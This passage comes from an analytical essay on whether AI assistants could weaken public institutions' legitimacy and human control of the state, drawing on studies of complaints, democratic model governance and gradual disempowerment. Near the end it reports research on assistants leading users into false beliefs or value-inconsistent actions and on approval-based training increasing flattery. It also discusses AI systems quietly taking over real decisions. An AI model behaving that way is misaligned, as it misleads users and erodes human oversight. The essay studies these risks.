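The preference for officials is consistent with *A Moral Agency Framework*, which uses the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost between people and machines. It argues that ethics sinks are avoidable because they result from choices about how to design the AI system and the office around it, and that managers who allow them are negligent. It proposes three rules. Lines of human accountability should be clear and just, and should lead up to elected politicians. People who work with AI should be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. An office should introduce AI only where this harms neither the office's legitimacy nor its ability to look after the public's long-term interests.

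At the council, the rule about human accountability would make a named officer responsible for every refusal. A tribunal could then question her and the council could discipline her, so the rule provides for debate and consequences. It provides information only if she can also check the system's work. If she has to sign 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She would be blamed for mistakes she had no time to find, much like the frontline staff behind Beijing's hotline.

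The rule about long-term interests rests partly on the value of having officials with different moral outlooks in an office. They notice different problems, and some of them will question an instruction or report a scandal. A single AI system is more likely to make the same mistake in every similar case, as happened with the 5,000 tenants.

These rules transfer badly to a private assistant. Its maker could name an executive responsible for advice about benefits, but that executive would ultimately answer to a board and shareholders whom the tenant does not elect.

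Appeals give a person a hearing and the chance of a different result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for an impartial "second look" with published deadlines, and for remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. Correcting the rule helps people who never complain. Suppose the council's AI system wrongly refused 5,000 claims, 200 tenants appealed, and all 200 won. The other 4,800 would still go without their money unless the tribunal could make the council reopen their cases.

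An appeal against a private assistant is hard to picture, because the assistant has only given advice. A company could not have staff review every conversation that disappoints someone, but it could take complaints from advice charities, which see enough tenants to spot a pattern, and commit to publishing a reply.

### Public input into a model's rules

The public could help write an assistant's rules instead of complaining afterwards. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging how much control passes from a company, or another body that can decide alone, to a democratic process, typically a group chosen by lot to represent the population. The scale is based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine.

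| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Writes rules that the company cannot veto |
| 4 | Writes binding rules, and starts automatically when certain conditions arise |
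| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a model to follow. It removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause to train a model that it released to the public. The exercise is close to level 1, because Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. A tenant in Britain had no part in it, although she may use the model.

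Up to level 2, the company makes the final decision. From level 3, the public can require a change in how the assistant treats everyone, which customers, courts and reporters can seldom do. But setting a rule does not by itself hold anyone to account for breaking it. A panel could require assistants to mention exceptions to benefit rules and never learn that the model was leaving them out. The panel would also need outsiders to test the assistants regularly, and the power to act on the results. Level 4 could provide this if, for example, the company had agreed that the panel would meet whenever more than 5% of sampled answers about benefits were wrong.

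Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend that everyone move quickly to the highest level, because a badly informed or unrepresentative panel with binding powers could commit a company to a bad decision. They also argue that democratic processes would cost companies less than forced reorganisation, reactive compliance with regulation or a loss of public trust. That is a good reason for companies to try level 1 but a weaker reason to accept level 3, because a company that mainly wants to be trusted may hope to get most of the benefit from consultation alone.

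### Tools that carry people's views into decisions

Other tools aim to change how public bodies listen. In *Democracy has a listening problem. These AI tools could actually help*, Noveck blames poor listening partly on a long-standing belief that ordinary people lack the time or competence to take part, which led institutions to run consultations as public relations. AI can now interview thousands of people and sort what they say, at a cost a council might be able to afford.

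Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether this helps people accept a decision that goes against them. They recruited 181 people in the United States with at least a year's work experience. Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. About half had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions.

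About half of the participants, chosen separately, saw an interactive map. It showed other people as figures, placed by the level of support for the proposal that an AI model predicted for each. These participants could click on a figure to read about that person's experience and hear excerpts from the interview. They had to look at three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

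The map raised participants' understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77 standard deviations and their trust in it by 0.71, which are large effects. It also raised willingness to comply by 0.34 and the sense of being heard by 0.29, though neither result was quite statistically significant. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but had little effect on trust or compliance. The study directly tested the link between feeling heard by an AI and accepting an unwelcome decision, and its results give the transfer argument little support.

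Combining the two worked less well than we would expect from either result alone. The map raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and took defeat harder. One of them said afterwards, "When it went my way... they must have listened", and admitted to feeling unheard after a loss. The protesting parents in Sweden judged their politicians in much the same way.

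A more serious problem is that the experiment's decisions were simulated. The researchers fixed each result beforehand, then chose which people appeared on each participant's map so that average support would match it. This was a sensible way to study how people respond to losing, but it means that the map greatly increased trust in a process whose outcome participants could not affect. One participant suspected that the vote percentages were false, then decided that the process was genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. A council could use the same tool to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. The map gives people information about other citizens and some of the experience of debate, but it does not impose consequences on anyone in power.

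The political scientist Berliner, in *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, doubts that better listening addresses the main problem. Politicians sometimes misjudge what people want, but he argues that more often they ignore people because the distribution of power gives them no incentive to listen. In that case, collecting more opinions will not make them more responsive, and may give their decisions "a veneer of legitimacy". Berliner was replying to optimists such as the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who thinks AI could make democracy more inclusive and deliberative, even on a global scale.

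His objection applies to some of the tenant's troubles better than to others. A tool that sorts complaints could help councillors at once if they don't realise that their letters confuse people, and Berliner accepts that public contributions can reveal such problems. But councillors would learn nothing from another 5,000 interviews if they already know that tenants want a higher savings limit and have decided that tenants' votes do not matter.

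The tools also give power to whoever sets them up. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* discusses Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that used a chatbot to find people whom conventional politics did not represent. Limits on what the chatbot would discuss, whether set by a person or built into the underlying system, partly determined in advance what the party could hear.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a use of AI that partly meets Berliner's objection. Organisers and independent auditors could use AI to compare what people asked for with what a public body later did, and publish a record of which suggestions the body adopted or discarded. Citizens would then get information about their officials, rather than the reverse. If the record showed that councillors had discarded hundreds of requests for clearer letters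 without giving a reason, a rival candidate could use it against them.

The record would have to be accurate, and few public bodies have the staff to check it. In one of Weinberg's hypothetical examples, 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 describe its effect on an immigrant neighbourhood, but the AI summary lists their concern under "community impact" or omits it. He recommends showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them object. Even if the record were perfect, the councillors would have little to fear if tenants seldom voted.

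## How a shift in legitimacy could weaken human control of the state

In the last step of the transfer argument, institutions lose the cooperation and complaints that keep them answerable. Complaints help even officials with little to fear from voters, because they reveal faults that nobody in the office has noticed. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* (2026) describes University of Manchester research that found that how seriously councils try to learn from complaints measurably affects residents' lives. The same research traced many complaints to national problems, such as inadequate funding, that no council could solve by listening.

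### When people stop complaining

Albert Hirschman developed his ideas about exit and voice while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries for freight. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that the customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The lost income also put little pressure on the railways because they could rely on public money. A council is in a similar position, since its budget barely depends on whether a particular tenant keeps asking it for help.

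Suppose a council wrongly refuses housing benefit to 1,000 tenants a year because its standard letter leaves out the exception for money held for relatives. Without AI assistants, 100 of them would complain. The council reviews any letter that draws 50 complaints, so it would find the mistake and pay all 1,000.

Now suppose assistants help 60 of those 100 people manage without the benefit, by finding them a cheaper flat or a charity grant. Only 40 complain, and the council never reviews the letter. The 60 may be satisfied, but the 900 who would never have complained lose the money that other people's complaints would have won for them. At £80 a week each, that is about £3.7 million a year. The companies that make the assistants may have records of 60 conversations that reveal the mistake, but they have no duty to tell the council.

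Hirschman thought that loyalty, or attachment to an organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain. Legitimacy matters here because if tenants stopped believing that the council was the right body to decide their claims, some of the remaining 40 might not bother to complain either.

It is hard to measure this kind of exit, because an office has no record of the complaints it did not receive.

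### When complaining gets cheaper

The available figures mostly suggest more complaints rather than fewer. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints about financial companies that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. AI had written or substantially altered 15.3% of such complaints by August 2023, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), and the share levelled off at 17.7% over the following year.

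*Generative complaints* presents monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and finds a broad increase in complaints over three years. It describes the evidence that AI is responsible as circumstantial, since people may also have become more willing to complain or have more to complain about.

The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* shows in more detail how such an increase affects an office. The Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about European Union institutions, handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024. It believes this is partly because people learned from AI tools that it exists. Complaints within its mandate rose from 875 to 1,241, so people did use voice more. But complaints outside its mandate rose from 1,389 to 2,249, which accounts for 70% of the increase. The office opened 19% more inquiries, or roughly one extra inquiry for every 15 extra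 complaints.

Similarly, the EU's data protection supervisor received 2,725 complaints in 2025, nearly five times as many as the year before, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor linked the rise to AI tools and rejected most of the complaints as inadmissible.

Misdirected complaints can keep staff from reading the useful ones. If assistants persuade 300 of the 1,000 tenants to complain about the council's letter, but also send the council 1,000 complaints about matters it does not control, the council will receive 1,300 complaints. If staff have time to read only 200 of these, chosen at random, they will read about 46 that concern the letter. That is fewer than the 50 they need to start a review, even though three times as many tenants have complained.

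Assistants can also be good at finding the right office. *The Moving Frontier* (2026) describes Hear Me Out, an Australian platform that uses AI to match plain-language complaints to the right body from more than 75. It helped with over 400 complaints in a six-month pilot in New South Wales, a third of them about police, legal, human rights and discrimination issues.

It is less clear whether AI helps people win. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the American financial regulator and estimated that using AI raised a consumer's chance of favourable relief by 6.9 percentage points. To separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it, they used an instrumental variable, something that changes how likely people are to use AI but should not otherwise affect the result. They also found signs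 that people with poorer prospects were more likely to use AI, so a simple comparison would make AI look less helpful than it is.

The evidence from American federal courts comes from simpler comparisons. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that people without lawyers brought 11.33% of civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. In two categories with especially large increases, a detector flagged some complaints as probably AI-written. These cited more legal authorities than the others, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%), and they were no more likely to win. AI may have made the complaints worse or brought in people with weaker cases. The people filing them were often doing so for the first time, so a few habitual litigants don't fully account for the increase.

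### How governments respond to the extra complaints

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which demand for a government service grew and an official or another reputable source attributed the growth to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 of the cases. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increases, some of which began before ChatGPT was released. They judge the effects so far to be moderate.

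In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools to help with the extra work. In 14, they made it harder to make submissions. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some responses to a consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for requests for government documents. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work, partly because a government can introduce a fee much faster than it can redesign a service. But fees deter poor people most. An AI assistant might help one tenant complain for the first time, while a new fee stops her neighbour, who has no assistant and had always written her own.

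AI-written complaints may also tell officials less about the people who send them. *Using AI to help you with your complaint*, published by Barnet Council in London, warns that AI can add laws that do not exist, mask people's vulnerabilities and hide what matters to them. The council accepts such complaints, but may take longer to deal with them or ask for a shorter version. If it also used AI to summarise them, the summary might leave out a tenant's account of her mother's illness, and nobody who could act on it would see it.

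### The gradual disempowerment argument

People could lose influence over the state without any change in how they complain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause this by taking over work that governments, companies and cultures now need people to do. AI would not need to rebel or suddenly become much more capable.

1. Large systems such as economies and states produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
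2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people's influence will weaken in both ways, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
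5. Problems in one system can spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If enough systems drift together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. In the council, explicit alignment comes from elections, tribunals and complaints. Implicit alignment comes from staff, such as a benefits officer who refuses to apply a rule she finds cruel, and from the council's need to keep people like her. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because every society has had it.

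A state depends on its citizens in at least three ways, the first of which is tax revenue. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If AI came to do most of the work, the government could tax the profits from AI instead.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and who have families among the people they control. With automated weapons and surveillance, a government would need fewer of them. The technology could also help it prevent protests before they begin.

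Finally, people write, interpret and enforce the law, often using discretion. If AI took over much of this work, laws could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI. The tenant already needs her assistant's help to understand the council's letter.

Citizens could end up with little effect on what the government does even as crime falls, services improve and elections continue. The paper calls this milder outcome relative disempowerment. In the extreme version, people also lose basic freedoms.

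### Rentier states

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show what happens when a state needs its citizens less. These states rely largely on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes. People who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics, and a government with plenty of oil money can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal.

For example, if a council raises £60 million of its £100 million budget from residents, and residents withhold a tenth of their payments, it loses £6 million and has to take notice. If it raises only £10 million from residents and the rest from a tax on AI companies, the same protest costs it £1 million.

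The comparison has limits. Norway was already a democracy with well-established institutions when it found oil, and it has remained one. Many of the countries where AI might replace taxpayers would also start with well-established institutions. Governments also respond to people who contribute little money. In many countries pensioners pay less tax than workers, yet politicians court them because they vote. The tenant can still take the council to a tribunal even though she receives money from it.

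The likely reply is that pensioners and tenants owe some of their protection to everyone else. Courts and elections survive partly because a government would face ruin if most of its workers, taxpayers and soldiers turned against it. If it no longer needed any of them, nobody could threaten it in that way. No known state has been in this position, so rentier states are only a rough guide.

Sharing the profits of AI would not fully solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on payments from the state, the state would gain economic power over them as they lost theirs over it. Everyone would then depend for income on a state that did not need them.

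### A state that needs people less and people who use it less

Legitimacy transfer involves citizens turning to the state less, while gradual disempowerment is mainly about the state's declining need for them. Kulveit and colleagues do write that most people lack easy access to limitless affection, patience and understanding from others, and that AI can readily supply these. But they treat this appeal as a reason for AI to spread through culture and personal life, not as a source of political authority.

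Each process could happen without the other. A government could replace its staff with AI, fund itself with taxes from AI companies and still be popular. Or tenants could take all their problems to AI assistants while the council still depended on those tenants for money, staff and votes.

In that second case, people who withdraw from the state still have some power over it. The council that gets £60 million from its residents has a strong reason to win them back, perhaps by answering letters faster. The danger is greater if both processes happen together. People stop complaining, so officials learn less about their own mistakes and services get worse, which gives more people a reason to go elsewhere. AI also makes the council less dependent on its residents, so it has less reason to win them back.

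Evidence supports part of this loop. Schmitz and colleagues cite research in which people's experience of public services strongly predicts their trust in government, so a worse service could plausibly drive people away. The rest is conjecture. No study has shown that using an assistant makes people less likely to vote, pay their taxes or obey the law, and average trust in government has held up in recent OECD surveys. No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI. The growth in complaints suggests that, for now, assistants are bringing people into contact with public bodies more often.

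### States that become too weak or keep only their outward form

A loss of legitimacy could also leave a state too weak, rather than too independent of its people. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to crush society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order, provide services or protect rights. Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of decision, could push a society toward either one. It could give the state more power to watch and control people, or empower private groups until the state loses legitimacy by comparison.

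The absent Leviathan is the closest of these ideas to legitimacy transfer. If assistants began to settle disputes between landlords and tenants, the courts could lose standing, as the informal councils did in rural Pakistan. But if a landlord ignored an assistant's ruling, the assistant could not send bailiffs to recover the deposit. The tenant would still need a court, and a court that had lost staff and public respect might not be able to help.

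A weak state could also turn into a despotic one. When people obey the law willingly, a government needs relatively few police and inspectors. If people stopped obeying because they no longer accepted its authority, it might use AI to force them. This is speculation, but it is one way a transfer of legitimacy could lead to the automated security forces that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI systems built to capture attention would worsen policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Institutions would devote their money and experts to one emergency after another until they no longer had the skill to question AI recommendations. Meanwhile, the values built into those systems would become outdated, and nobody would be able to change them. Elections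 would continue and representatives would approve the recommendations, but the AI systems would make the real decisions.

The state would keep the elections and parliaments that lead people to accept its authority, so they might go on accepting it after losing control of the state. In the transfer argument, by contrast, people stop regarding institutions as legitimate before they lose control of them. If Sahoo is right, a survey showing steady trust in parliament would be weak evidence that people still control the state.

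Sahoo supports the argument with a simulation in which people lose the ability to regain control within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, which nobody can yet check against a real government.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. A new benefits officer who always accepts the system's answer, for example, may never learn when money held for a relative should not count, and she has no reason to discuss hard cases with her colleagues. The council would then deserve less trust, whether or not tenants noticed. This is a plausible account of how an office could lose its skills, but the evidence falls far short of showing that AI destroys institutions. New York's chatbot gave bad advice for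 years, yet reporters, an auditor and a new mayor could still expose it and shut it down.

### Why a personal AI might not be enough

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks that giving everyone an AI loyal to them would help a little but would not solve the problem. As an illustration, he imagines that people hold 60% of the agency in the world, meaning the power to pursue goals, while companies and states hold 20% each. Companies and states would get AI representatives too, and they could afford better ones.

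If AI doubled what individuals could do and made companies and states five times as capable, the original 60, 20 and 20 would become 120, 100 and 100. Individuals would be twice as powerful, but their share of the total would fall from 60% to 37.5%.

Big companies already have better lawyers than their customers, but Kulveit argues that both sides currently think with human brains, which limits a company's advantage. A clever customer can outwit a company whose decision depends on one employee, but her cheap AI is less likely to outwit the company's much more powerful and expensive one. AI could also stop large organisations from losing information and time as decisions pass between many people. Copies of a company's AI could share everything and work towards the same goal, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things.

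How much unequal AI matters depends on the kind of dispute. The tenant's appeal has a right answer, and a tribunal can apply the rule even if the council has a better AI. Her assistant only needs to be good enough to explain whose money it is. If she is negotiating her rent with a large property company, there may be no right answer, and the company's better AI could cost her money every month. Kulveit says that the effect of unequal AI on bargaining is uncertain, and that his group had to cut its experiments on this almost to nothing for lack of funding.

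He concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. An assistant can help the tenant use her right to appeal, but it cannot create that right or make the council obey the tribunal.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were already giving up their judgment to an AI assistant. They used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured the potential for three kinds of harm: the user could form false beliefs from the conversation, hand moral judgments over to the AI, or let it take decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values.

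The paper gives the political example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or lead her to put economic growth first when she cares more about nature. If she asked it to write her comment to the planners, it might also produce one that does not reflect her view. The planners would then receive her comment without learning what she wanted.

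The table shows the main results.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential in judgments or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
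| Moderate or severe potential, society and culture | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Under 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 of them daily. Actual harm is probably more common than the signs of it suggest, since a user who regrets following advice may never return to tell the assistant. The study found no signs that users had made moral judgments at odds with their own values, although such judgments would be hard to detect from a conversation.

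When users rated conversations, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential to harm them more often than average. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. A company that trains its assistant on user approval may therefore make this problem worse, just as such training can increase flattery.

The study is suggestive at best as evidence about politics. Its closest category to politics, "society and culture", also covers much else. The researchers could not follow users to see how they voted or whether they complained to a public body. They also did not count ways that assistants make people more capable, so an accurate appeal written for a tenant would not appear as a gain.

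Some users treated Claude as an authority. In the most extreme cases, they called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. That is alarming, but these users were submitting to Claude in their private lives. The transfer argument requires people to think an assistant has the right to make decisions that bind others, and this behavior doesn't show that they do.

The study by Sharma and colleagues may be more relevant to gradual disempowerment. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI replaces people outright, workers will compete with others who use AI. If those who let AI make their value judgments get more done, they could win jobs and influence. A council might promote the officer who approves the AI's decisions fastest. Human officials would still be in charge, but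 their own judgment would count for less and less.

### How quickly institutions change

Governments may take much longer to adopt AI than these arguments suggest. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think that how quickly its effects are felt will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on improvements in AI. If so, states could still need clerks, soldiers and taxpayers long after AI can replace them. Kapoor and colleagues urge governments to use the time to reform institutions, and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

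Bullock and colleagues give an example of such delays, even though they expect AGI to transform government. A tax department tested an AI system for finding fraudulent firms. The system identified some, and inspectors confirmed that these firms did not exist. The department still acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that an organisation that insists on keeping people in charge will lose to competitors that do not. This argument is more convincing for companies than for councils. A company may go bankrupt if its rivals use cheaper AI, but a council has no rival in its own town. It may still face tight budgets and a government that wants savings, but voters can choose to pay for human officials if they value them. Armies are under more pressure, because a country that refuses to automate its defences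 may fear one that does.

Slow institutions could still be a problem if the public changes faster than they do. People can start using an assistant immediately, but a court may need new staff, software and sometimes a new law to handle the extra cases. In 2025, for example, complaints to the European Ombudsman rose 54%, while its inquiries rose only 19%. An office that falls further behind every year will look even worse compared with an assistant that answers immediately.

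But some reforms are quick. In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering complaints that arrived by email. People who email now get a standard reply that explains what the office can do and directs them to an online form that guides them through the information the office needs. Complaints outside its mandate fell from about 67% of the total in the first ten months of the year to 47% in November and December. Some people with good complaints may also have given up when they saw the form, but the figures don't measure how many did.
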